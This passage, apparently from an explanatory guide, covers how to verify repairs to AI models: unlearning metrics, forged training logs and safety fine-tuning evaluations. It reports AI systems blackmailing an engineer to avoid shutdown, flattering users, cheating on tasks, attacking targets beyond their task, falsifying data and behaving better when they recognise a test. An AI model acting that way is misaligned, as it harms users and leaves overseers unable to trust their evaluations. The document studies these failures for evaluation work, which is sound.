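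The argument for staying outside a company is that evaluators who work inside it tend to use what it gives them. An auditor who only reran the retailer's probe would get the same clean result as the engineers, and it would be no better as evidence. Transluce can use some of its own tools at OpenAI, which should help, but its staff need OpenAI's approval and will work on devices OpenAI provides. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell its team unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. Evaluators who hope to be invited back may also hesitate to annoy the company, though there is no evidence that this has happened here.

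Assessors described as "embedded" can also have less access than the term suggests. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

Redaction matters less for some repairs than it does for a public judgement about risk. The retailer has a good reason not to publish its auditor's test prompts, since the engineers could train on them. That reason doesn't apply to the number of prompts, the number of failures or the rule for grading borderline replies, and nobody else can judge the passing result without them.

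A single auditor can have most of the advantages of both positions by working in the right order. The retailer's auditor would begin with only the returns policy and the model. The model would be connected to the real ordering system, because it might correct a customer in words and still send her a return label. Before meeting the engineers, the auditor would define the flaw, write the prompts and grading rules, and run the tests. After running them, the auditor would ask for the fine-tuning data, the number of candidate repairs the engineers discarded, and the probe's scores after each round. Those scores would show that the engineers had kept fine-tuning until the probe flagged nothing, so the auditor would disregard the probe's clean result.

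## Verifying that a model has unlearned something

Suppose a customer asks the retailer to delete everything it holds about her, including 40 support conversations that the engineers used to fine-tune the support model. The retailer can easily delete the transcripts, but the model may still give out her address. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data. Developers want it for private and copyrighted material, and for dangerous knowledge.

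The data to remove are called the forget set, $D_f$, and the rest of the training data are the retain set, $D_r$. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, state the usual aim as

$$M_{\text{unl}}(y \mid x) \approx M_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

for every question $x$ and answer $y$ in the training data. Here $M_{\text{unl}}$ is the unlearned model and $M_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, trained on the retain set alone. This is an unusually clear standard for a repair, because the right behaviour is whatever the reference model does, including its guesses. If the reference model guesses that the customer lives in London because many customers do, the unlearned model may guess London too.

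Retraining a large model for every deletion request is far too expensive, and a developer who could afford to do so could release the retrained model instead of using unlearning. Researchers therefore test unlearning mostly on small models, where they can afford to retrain one as a reference. Developers of large models usually have to verify unlearning without a reference.

### A loss and a metric made of the same numbers

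For an answer to a question, let $\ell$ be the average loss per token, which is minus the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives each correct token. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, write the loss for a common method called GradDiff as

$$L = -\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\ell] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}[\ell]$$

Each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a dataset, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ set the balance between forgetting and retaining. Training lowers $L$, which makes the correct answers less probable on the forget set and keeps them probable on the retain set.

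A common metric for whether the model has forgotten an answer is its probability, averaged over tokens:

$$P = e^{-\ell}$$

Since $-\ell$ is the logarithm of $P$, the forgetting part of the loss is the average logarithm of the metric. If training takes an answer from $P = 0.9$ to $P = 0.1$, $\ell$ rises from about 0.1 to 2.3. An engineer who reports the fall in $P$ is therefore reporting training progress on a different scale.

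Another popular metric is membership inference, which uses a model's outputs to guess whether an example was in its training data. The simplest version classifies an example as training data if its loss $\ell$ is low. A report could therefore list a training loss, an answer probability and a privacy score that all depend on $\ell$.

That number, $\ell$, can rise on the forget set without the model losing the knowledge. For instance, the model might have learned to say "I don't know" to one wording of a question. Dorna and colleagues cite work in which rephrasing the questions raised "unlearned" models' scores tenfold.

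### Testing whether the knowledge is gone

One test is to train the unlearned model briefly on the forget set, do the same with the reference model, and compare how much each one's score rises. The reference model has never met these facts. If the unlearned model learns them much faster, it probably hadn't lost them. Dorna and colleagues calculate

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{reference model's gain}}{\text{unlearned model's gain}},\ 1\right)$$

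If the reference model's score rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and the unlearned model's rises from 0.2 to 0.6, $R$ is 0.25.

Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely, can also expose knowledge that unlearning left behind. Unlearning usually makes small changes to the weights, to avoid damaging other abilities, and rounding can undo small changes. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and the quantised model keeps only one decimal place, both values become 0.5. Rounding adds no information about the forget set, so any answer that comes back must still have been recoverable. The score is

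$$Q = \min\left(\frac{\text{score before quantisation}}{\text{score after quantisation}},\ 1\right)$$

where a higher score means the model seems to know more. This test needs no reference model.

Engineers can also look for the knowledge in the model's activations. Finding it there is good evidence that unlearning failed, but not finding it is only weak evidence that unlearning worked. Probes become less accurate as a model changes, and word embeddings still held gender information after researchers had removed it from one direction. Dorna and colleagues tried decoding a middle layer of their models directly into words, but the results were so poor for all the models that they left the test out of their evaluation.

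### Sixty models with a known history

Dorna and colleagues used retraining and quantisation to test which metrics can be trusted. They worked with the TOFU benchmark, which has 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors, so a model can learn about these authors only from the researchers' own training. The forget set was a tenth of the benchmark, or 400 questions with answers, and the model was a Llama with about a billion weights.

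They first measured each metric's faithfulness, which they define as the AUROC with which it separates models trained on the forget set's facts from models trained without them. They trained 30 models with the facts, sometimes paraphrased or rewritten as biographies. They trained another 30 without the facts, giving some of them wrong answers to the same questions or biographies of celebrities instead.

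To measure robustness, they made about 400 unlearned models with eight methods. For each metric, they discarded models that had lost more than 20% of their general usefulness and models that the metric itself still classed as knowing the facts. They then quantised or briefly retrained the remaining models. Robustness is the harmonic mean of $Q$ and $R$, so a low value means that the metric had passed many models whose knowledge then came back. These are five of the twelve metrics:

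| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength (how little of an answer the model needs before it can finish it) | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio (probability of a right answer against a wrong one) | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Membership inference from the loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

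Membership inference is among the best metrics at separating the 60 models, but its 0.48 is what a metric would get if its score roughly doubled after quantisation. It is therefore one of the most faithful metrics, but also one of those that quantisation changes most easily.

Faithfulness and robustness differ so much partly because none of the 60 models had been through unlearning. An AUROC of 0.93 measures how well the metric detects knowledge that nobody has tried to remove. Verifying a repair depends on how often the metric misses knowledge that remains after failed unlearning, and the robustness columns come closer to measuring this.

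### Choosing a model and judging it

Dorna and colleagues also compared the eight unlearning methods, trying up to 27 settings for each. They chose the best setting by how much the model had forgotten and how useful it still was. Their privacy score measures how closely a model matches a reference model under membership inference. They left this score out of the choice because a real developer wouldn't have the reference model.

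| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Reference | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 |

The reference model, which never saw the data, scores only 0.31 for forgetting, because some answers are easy to guess. GradDiff's 0.97 is therefore too high. It made the right answers so improbable that the resulting model behaved less like the reference model than the original model did. NPO, which penalises the same answers more gently, had the same problem. GradDiff ranked first of the eight methods when the ranking used only forgetting and usefulness, but last when it included privacy.

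In this comparison the privacy score worked as a held-out check, and it revealed a failure that had improved the scores on the selection metrics. But the forgetting metrics were used both to choose the settings and to rank the methods. Dorna and colleagues note that the field has no standard for which metrics to use for choosing a model and which for the final evaluation. They think it is fair to tune on the forget set, since it contains the data the developer wants to remove. That is reasonable for making the repair, but the final evaluation then needs something that was not used for tuning.

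### The Unlearning Depth Score

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, propose a metric that doesn't depend on the unlearned model's own answers. It needs the original model, the reference model and the unlearned model, and works like this:

1. Give the original model a question with its correct answer, and record the log-probability of the key part of the answer, such as a name.
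2. Run the same text through the reference model. Copy its activations at one layer into the original model, at the positions where the model predicts the key words, and let the original model finish its calculation. The log-probability falls by some amount $\Delta_1$, because the reference model's activations lack the knowledge.
3. Repeat this for every layer, and keep the layers where $\Delta_1$ is above 0.05. These are the layers that carry the knowledge.
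4. Do the same with activations from the unlearned model, and call the fall $\Delta_2$.
5. At each layer, divide $\Delta_2$ by $\Delta_1$ and limit the result to between 0 and 1. If the unlearned model's activations do as much damage as the reference model's, the layer has lost the knowledge and the ratio is 1. If they do no damage, the knowledge is intact and the ratio is 0.
6. Average the ratios, giving more weight to layers with a larger $\Delta_1$:

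$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta_{1,l}\,\text{clip}(\Delta_{2,l}/\Delta_{1,l},\,0,\,1)}{\sum_l \Delta_{1,l}}$$

The score for a model is the average over all the questions.

In one example, the key phrase in the answer was "historical fiction". At layer 13, the reference model's activations lowered its log-probability by 1.299 and the unlearned model's by only 0.299, so that layer had lost 23% of the knowledge. The score over all layers was 0.209. A simpler method, which decodes each layer directly into words, gave 0.801. Unlearning had apparently rearranged the activations so that the fixed decoder couldn't recover the answer from them, but the original model's later layers still could.

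Scores for individual questions are also useful. One model that had learned to answer "I don't know" about the forget set scored 0.624 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on names, book titles and everything else. A test made mostly of yes-or-no questions would have given a far too favourable result.

Lee and colleagues compared 20 metrics using 60 models whose history was known and 150 unlearned models. The Unlearning Depth Score ranked first, with an AUROC of 0.971 for faithfulness and 0.932 for robustness. A cut-off of 0.77 best separated models that had the knowledge from those that did not.

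Unlike Dorna and colleagues, they calculated robustness by penalising a metric whether its score rose or fell, because quantisation can damage a model's writing and so lower some scores even though the model has forgotten nothing more. Under the new formula, and on different models, loss-based membership inference scored 0.935 for robustness to quantisation instead of 0.48. The change of formula can't explain the whole increase, since a metric whose score doubles gets 0.5 under the old formula and 0.67 under the new one. A metric's robustness evidently depends a good deal on which unlearned models it is tested on.

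### Whether the score is independent of its stress tests

Lee and colleagues go too far in suggesting that developers could use the new score in place of quantisation and retraining tests because it is so stable under both. Stability means only that the score hardly changes. To replace the tests, it would have to predict which models will give the answers again after quantisation or retraining. Lee and colleagues themselves explain that brief retraining can quickly restore a model's answers without much changing the deeper knowledge that the score measures, so a model could start giving the answers again while its score stayed the same.

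The stress tests also can't serve as independent confirmation of the metric, because they helped determine its first-place ranking. The cut-off of 0.77 and the AUROC of 0.971 come from the same 60 models, and all the results come from one benchmark of invented authors. Results from a new benchmark, or from a kind of stress test not used in the ranking, would be better evidence.

The score's value for a particular model depends on whether it misses the same failures as the stress tests. Engineers could measure this on models in which unlearning is known to have failed. There is some reason to expect the score to add information, since GradDiff trains on answer probabilities and the score comes from activations inside another model. The case is weaker for RMU, a method that pushes activations towards a random target, because the repair and the check both work on activations. If RMU scrambled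 the activations badly enough, the original model might fail to read knowledge that was still there.

A high score can also accompany an obvious failure. Models unlearned with a method called UNDIAL scored 0.871, well above the cut-off, but only 0.091 on how well they matched the reference model under membership inference.

Lee and colleagues also recommend using the score to choose settings. When they did so for NPO, the chosen model's score rose by 0.199. That model may well be better, but because the score was used to select the repair, it was no longer a held-out check on it.

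The score's other weakness is that it needs a reference model. Without one, engineers can still use the steps that involve only the unlearned model, which rank models in almost the same order as the full score (a rank correlation of 0.994). But the result has no fixed scale, so it can show that one model forgot more than another but not whether either forgot enough.

### Multi-step questions and pictures

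A model that can't state a fact may still be able to use it. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, give the example of a model that has unlearned that a man was a citizen of France but might still be able to name the continent where he held citizenship. They wrote questions with six logical structures, including chains of facts like this one and ruling out alternatives. For each type, they measured how much of the original model's accuracy unlearning had removed.

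On an 8-billion-parameter Llama, gradient ascent (GradDiff without the retain set) cut accuracy by 72% on direct questions and 83% on chains, but by only 33% on questions solved by elimination. A method that shifts the model's attention cut accuracy by 6% on direct questions and 71% on elimination, and raised it by 55% on questions that apply a general rule to a case. Testing with only the usual direct questions would therefore make gradient ascent look too effective and the attention method not effective enough.

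Some of the remaining accuracy may come from guesswork, or from sound inference from facts that the model was supposed to keep. Qian and colleagues compare each model with the original, not with a retrained reference model, which might also get some of these questions right by elimination. Their quantisation results are harder to explain in this way. After gradient ascent on the same Llama, quantisation brought back 86% of the forgotten answers to direct questions and 89% of those to multi-step ones. With a method called PALU, it brought back only 4% and 13%, but PALU halved the model's performance on a set of reasoning tasks.

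Models that take both images and text can leak supposedly unlearned knowledge through either. If engineers test only with photographs of a person, they may not notice that the model still answers when someone types the name. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compared ten unlearning methods on such models and combined forgetting, usefulness and robustness into one overall score. The original model, which still had all the knowledge, scored 0.622. The reference model, which had never learned the material to be forgotten, scored 0.638, and two unlearned models scored 0.647. Because the original and reference models differ by only 0.016, the overall score is not much use for deciding whether to accept a repair.

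Chen and colleagues selected each model on the same data they used to report its forgetting and usefulness, but they did not use robustness to select it. Gradient ascent had the best robustness, 0.881, mainly because the model could hardly answer anything, as its usefulness of 0.066 shows.

They also tested 13 metrics in much the same way as Dorna and colleagues, with quite different results. Truth ratio scored 0.992 for retraining, compared with 0.43 on text. BLEU, which counts the phrases an answer shares with the correct one, came first overall. A ranking may not carry over from one kind of model to another, so someone choosing a metric for a new kind of model should test it on that kind.

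### Why the final weights can't prove unlearning

All these tests can show that unlearning failed. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that no test of the weights, however good, can prove that it succeeded.

Each training step uses a small batch of examples and moves the weights by the average of the changes computed from each example. Different batches can have nearly the same average, so a batch without the customer's conversation may have moved the weights almost identically to one that included it. If such a batch exists for every step that used her conversation, the same final weights could have come from training with or without it. A definition of unlearning that refers only to the weights would then count the model as having unlearned her conversation before anyone had changed the model.

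Thudi and colleagues compare this to a Lego castle built with bricks borrowed from friends. If one friend wants a brick back and another has lent an identical one, the builder can hand over the spare and leave the castle alone.

A training log doesn't prove that the model has unlearned the customer's data either. If the retailer records the weights after each step and the batch that produced them, an auditor can repeat any step and check that it leads to the recorded weights, within a small tolerance because computers round slightly differently. But the retailer already has the genuine log, so it could replace each batch that includes the customer with one that doesn't but produces nearly the same weights. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They tried it on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, by sampling many batches without the chosen example and keeping the one that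 came closest to the recorded step. The forged steps missed the recorded weights by less than 0.0001, and by about 0.000001 when the batches were large.

This was a small experiment, and a stricter auditor might catch such forgeries. The proof also requires the owner to have plenty of data and be free to choose the batches. But the argument still shows that the weights and the log are compatible with both histories, which is all it has to show. This matters most when the owner has a reason to cheat, since an honest retailer can rely on its own log to check what the model learned from.

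### Records that could prove it

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning has to be a claim about the procedure, with evidence that the owner carried it out. Cryptography can supply some of that evidence. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the owner retrains without the deleted data and publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check that a calculation was correct without seeing the data or the weights.

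Their system prevents two kinds of forgery. The owner has to publish a commitment to the training data, which works like a cryptographic fingerprint, so it can't swap examples later without detection. It also has to select the batches with randomness that anyone can verify, so it can't search for convenient ones. Near-copies remain a problem, because the model will learn much the same thing from another customer's transcript if it is almost identical to the deleted one. Wang and colleagues can flag such examples, but someone still has to decide what to do about them.

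The timing of the commitment also matters. In *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025), the owner commits to all the training examples before learning which ones it must delete. The method works only for models whose loss is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, which excludes neural networks.

A proof that someone ran an unlearning procedure shows that the model forgot the data only if the procedure is effective. Retraining without the data removes its influence by design, but most unlearning methods are approximate. In *ZK-APEX* (2025), proofs certify that the owner applied the agreed operation to the agreed model, but tests still have to establish how much the model forgot.

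Some approximate methods come with a mathematical guarantee. For every possible set of outcomes $S$, the unlearned model and a model made without the forget set have to satisfy

$$P(M_{\text{unl}} \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(M_{\text{ref}} \in S) + \delta$$

and the same with the two models exchanged. When $\delta$ is 0 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, no outcome is more than about 11% likelier under one than the other, so no test can separate them well. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, check such claims by running the whole procedure many times. In each run they include a random half of some chosen batches in training, unlearn them, and try to tell from the final model which batches had been there. If they guess right much more often than chance, $\varepsilon$ must be large.

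For methods with a guarantee, the audit found only very small lower limits on $\varepsilon$. For methods without one, including gradient ascent and fine-tuning on the retain set, the limits often exceeded 50, which allows one outcome to be more than $10^{21}$ times more likely under one model than the other. A small lower limit doesn't prove the guarantee, since a better guesser might establish a higher one. But the audit examines the procedure, and Thudi and colleagues say that a claim of unlearning should be about the procedure.

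### One deletion request

The retailer fine-tunes its support model afresh every three months, and the next run will leave out the customer's 40 conversations. Until then it wants to unlearn them. It has no reference model, so it uses strangers instead: 19 customers whose conversations never entered the training data. (All the numbers are invented.)

1. Staff outside the repair team write down the claim, which is that the model knows no more about this customer than about a stranger. They search the training data for copies of her conversations, such as forwarded complaints, and add them to the forget set.
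2. They write 20 direct questions and 20 multi-step questions about her and about each stranger. The engineers don't see the questions.
3. The engineers unlearn the forget set. They may use answer probabilities to choose the settings, and they record how many versions they tried.
4. The staff put the questions to the original model, the unlearned model and a quantised copy. They also make 20 more copies of the unlearned model, train each one briefly on a different person's conversations, and ask it the direct questions about that person.

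If the model has forgotten the customer, she is one of 20 strangers and has a 1 in 20 chance of getting the highest score, so a highest score counts as a failure. Over four checks, a sound model would fail at least one up to 20% of the time, which is acceptable if a failure only means fine-tuning again early. A score well below all the strangers' would also need investigating, because the gap could reveal that she had asked for deletion.

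| Check | Customer, original model | Customer, unlearned model | Strangers, unlearned model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 17 of 20 | 3 | 1 to 5 | Pass |
| Multi-step questions | 13 of 20 | 4 | 2 to 6 | Pass |
| Direct questions, quantised | 17 of 20 | 4 | 1 to 5 | Pass |
| Direct questions, after brief retraining | 19 of 20 | 15 | 6 to 11 | Fail |

The original model's scores show that it is possible to fail each check. The Unlearning Depth Score isn't on the list because it has no pass mark without a reference model.

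The retailer should reject this repair. The model relearned the customer's details much faster than it learned any stranger's, so some trace of them probably remained. If the engineers adjusted the unlearning until the last check also passed, they would be tuning the repair to the check. Bringing the next fine-tuning forward is safer, starting from the version saved before the model saw any support conversations. An auditor can compare the list of transcripts used with a fingerprint of the training data that the retailer published before the request arrived.

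The staff then delete the test copies, one of which has just relearned the customer's details. They ask the new model the direct questions before deleting her transcripts and the questions about her. If she still scores higher than all 19 strangers, the most likely explanation is that the search in the first step missed a copy of her conversations.

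## Verifying safety fine-tuning

Safety fine-tuning is meant to stop a model from doing unwanted things, such as helping with crimes, deceiving people or flattering them. The retailer's repair is a small example. Someone verifying unlearning can define the right result as a model that never saw the data. Safety fine-tuning has no such reference, because nobody has a copy of the same model without the bad behaviour. Developers therefore judge the result mostly by tests, which often have a lot in common with the training.

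### Where training and testing overlap

Developers usually start with red-teaming, which means trying to provoke bad behaviour on purpose. They train the model on similar prompts with good replies, score the new version on a test suite, and repeat until the score is good enough. Each step can share something with the final test:

| Step | What the developers do | What it can share with the final test |
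|---|---|---|
| Find | Write prompts until the model misbehaves | The definition of the flaw, and the people |
| Train | Generate thousands of similar prompts and keep the replies that an AI judge approves | The test cases in all but wording, and the source of labels if the same judge grades the test |
| Score | Run a suite built around the same red-team findings | The instrument, before and after |
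| Choose | Keep the version with the best score | The optimisation target |

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when Anthropic followed this loop closely. In 2025, Anthropic had tested models with fictional dilemmas in which, for example, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first tried generating tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the tests. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, then measured how often the model misbehaved in three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

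| Fine-tuning data | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar scenarios, with acceptable replies | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with replies that reason about ethics | About 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same kind | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | About 1% |

The tests can't distinguish between the last two rows, but a broader automated assessment could, and the model trained on advice did best on it. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on scenarios like the test can suppress the measured behaviour without reducing misalignment much in general, which makes the remaining misalignment harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations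 very different from those in its training.

The format of the training matters too. Kaplan describes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then became misaligned in other ways. Safety training on chat prompts made the model look aligned in chat tests, but not when it worked as an agent, where it still misbehaved. This is another reason for the retailer to check return labels as well as replies.

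Training close to a test can evidently also produce a broad repair. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents design fine-tuning that improved several safety benchmarks at once. The best methods reduced all ten kinds of failure they targeted, and the gains carried over to tests beyond those benchmarks. Using several different benchmarks may make a narrow fix less likely to succeed. But Anthropic notes that the wider tests are only proxies for real misbehaviour, and that nobody checked whether the gains survive extensive further training. Developers therefore need a held-out check to find out whether a repair is broad.

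### The GPT-4o update that passed its checks

The best-documented failure of pre-release checks for sycophancy involved an ordinary update rather than a repair. OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

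The update's scores on OpenAI's test datasets generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing the results, and those users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about tone than about sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

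The A/B test had a weakness because OpenAI's A/B tests use users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of their measures, and the update had added the same ratings as a reward in training. If people tend to approve of a model that agrees with them, training on their approval would make the model more agreeable and also improve its A/B results. OpenAI says only that the A/B test lacked the right signals, but this overlap probably helps explain why.

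The expert testers' judgement had played no part in the training, so it was the most independent evidence available. Whether OpenAI should have listened is harder to judge, because testers who find something slightly off before every launch would be little help, and the company doesn't report how often they had raised similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mostly promised changes to the model, such as better training techniques and standing instructions that discourage sycophancy. The fuller account promised changes to the checks. OpenAI would:

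- add tests for sycophancy to its release process;
- treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when someone is testing it may behave well only then. Suppose it recognises a share $a$ of the test conversations. The failure rate that the test measures is

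$$p_{\text{test}} = a\,p_{\text{recognised}} + (1 - a)\,p_{\text{unrecognised}}$$

The model might misbehave in 5% of the conversations it takes for real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 10% of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 4.5%. If fine-tuning raises recognition to 60%, the measured rate falls to 2%. Fine-tuning seems to have removed more than half of the flaw, although the model treats real users as it did before.

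Training on scenarios like the test could plausibly cause such a rise. Anthropic withheld the full results of its tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 for blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model often wrote that it was being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done, according to the model's system card (the developer's published report on its safety and testing), quoted by Willison (2025). According to Kutasov and colleagues, these two are also the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling those tests. Such training can't be the whole explanation, since later models also recognise many tests.

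Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model's awareness of tests and its reasoning about being graded are significant and "not always verbalized", so Anthropic can't measure them just by searching what the model writes. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, from the same month, reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

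By November, Anthropic was also looking in the models' internals for signs that they recognised tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema explains the method used for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of the test to something the model chose to do. 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The objection seems fair, because a reader can't correct a failure rate without $p_{\text{unrecognised}}$.

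One way to estimate the effect is to change only what the model believes about the situation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave two Anthropic models a task with a forbidden shortcut, with and without an opening line saying the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line might also have reminded the models to behave. Still, the experiment is easy to copy, and it measures the effect on behaviour, which counting how often a model recognises a test does not.

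The retailer's small model probably doesn't reason about tests. But it may have learned to correct customers only in conversations that resemble its fine-tuning data, and if the test prompts also resemble that data, the formula still applies.

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how OpenAI tries to keep its tests separate from its training. The card compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, much as one would compare a model before and after a repair.

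The design of some comparisons favours Astra. OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) with attacks that other AI models had produced to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI points out that the earlier models naturally do badly on these attacks. To test whether Astra's resistance was more general, OpenAI took half of the attacks from an attacker model that had not supplied any training data.

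Other tests are more independent of the training. OpenAI built the first two in this table after Astra's training finished. It built the third after a security incident, and says it created no training tasks specifically to target that test.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get around a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Tries to get around a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
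| Attacks a planted target outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Severe flags in 54,218 replayed tasks | 73 | 34 |

For the last row, OpenAI took past tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had both models write that turn with simulated tools. A monitor then flagged misbehaviour. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, so the awareness expressed in its reasoning doesn't explain the improvement.

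Awareness that Astra didn't write down could still explain some of the fall in flags, and so could a problem with the monitor. OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and it reports elsewhere in the card that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, so the monitor could have had less evidence to detect. Running known cases of misbehaviour by each model through the monitor would help to show how much of the fall this explains.

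Outside testers found attacks that a reader who knew only about OpenAI's planted target would not have expected. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra very difficult simulated hacking exercises, with internet access apparently left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions.

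Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Because of this, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo Research does not regard the low rates as substantial evidence either way. OpenAI also acknowledges that tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded can be treated much like tests it saw in training, and that an absence of failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. The tests built after training are good evidence that Astra improved in the kinds of situations they cover, but its behavior when it doesn't suspect a test is much less certain.

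### Training data that passes inspection

Inspecting the fine-tuning data instead of the model may not avoid these problems, because harmful data can look harmless. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used a collection of conversations that passes OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data. Removing rows that a language model predicted would cause trouble often reduced misalignment in models trained on the rest. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) finds that data that weakens a model's safety often looks benign, and names failed tool calls as one possible source of such data.

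A correct verdict on one batch of data may not hold once developers mix that batch with another. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a small model on 5,000 lists of numbers written for a user called Michael. The model that wrote the lists had been told to answer only in German, though the lists contained no words. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, it answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. The researchers suggest that because the first batch always combined the number task with the name, training did not single out the name until the ordinary lists provided a contrast.

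The same thing happened with worse behaviour. A model trained on examples of cheating, together with an instruction that invited it, gave misaligned replies 6.7% of the time under that instruction. With ordinary examples mixed in, that rate was 15.7%, but the rate under a normal instruction stayed at about 4.5%. The rates under the cheating instruction are somewhat high because Clarke and colleagues used the worst point of each training run. They also used small models and data made for the purpose, so it isn't clear how often this happens by accident.

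Verification should test the finished model, after training on the whole mixture, both with and without any cue that sets one part of the data apart. Suppose every conversation in which the retailer's assistant corrects a customer begins with an order number, and the ordinary conversations in the mixture don't. The model could learn to correct only customers who give an order number. A reviewer would see nothing wrong with either set of conversations, and a test in which every customer gives an order number would miss the problem.

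### Whether a fall is larger than the noise

Suppose a developer reports that safety fine-tuning cut a model's rate of misaligned replies from 0.9% to 0.4%. Kaplan uses the same figures for a rise, but the arithmetic is the same. With 1,000 replies from each version, that is 9 misaligned replies before fine-tuning and 4 after. Two samples of that size from an unchanged model with a rate in between would differ by five or more misaligned replies about one time in five, so the fall could easily be chance. Detecting a real change of this size 80% of the time takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version.

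Most tests don't have 4,000 independent replies, because many replies answer the same question or rewordings of it. In Kaplan's data, rewordings increased the variance of a comparison up to threefold, which would raise the number of replies needed to about 12,000. If all the replies come from eight questions, as in one well-known test of misalignment, there are only eight independent cases. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that such tests typically have from fewer than ten to about fifty questions, so the measured rate depends heavily on which questions the researchers chose.

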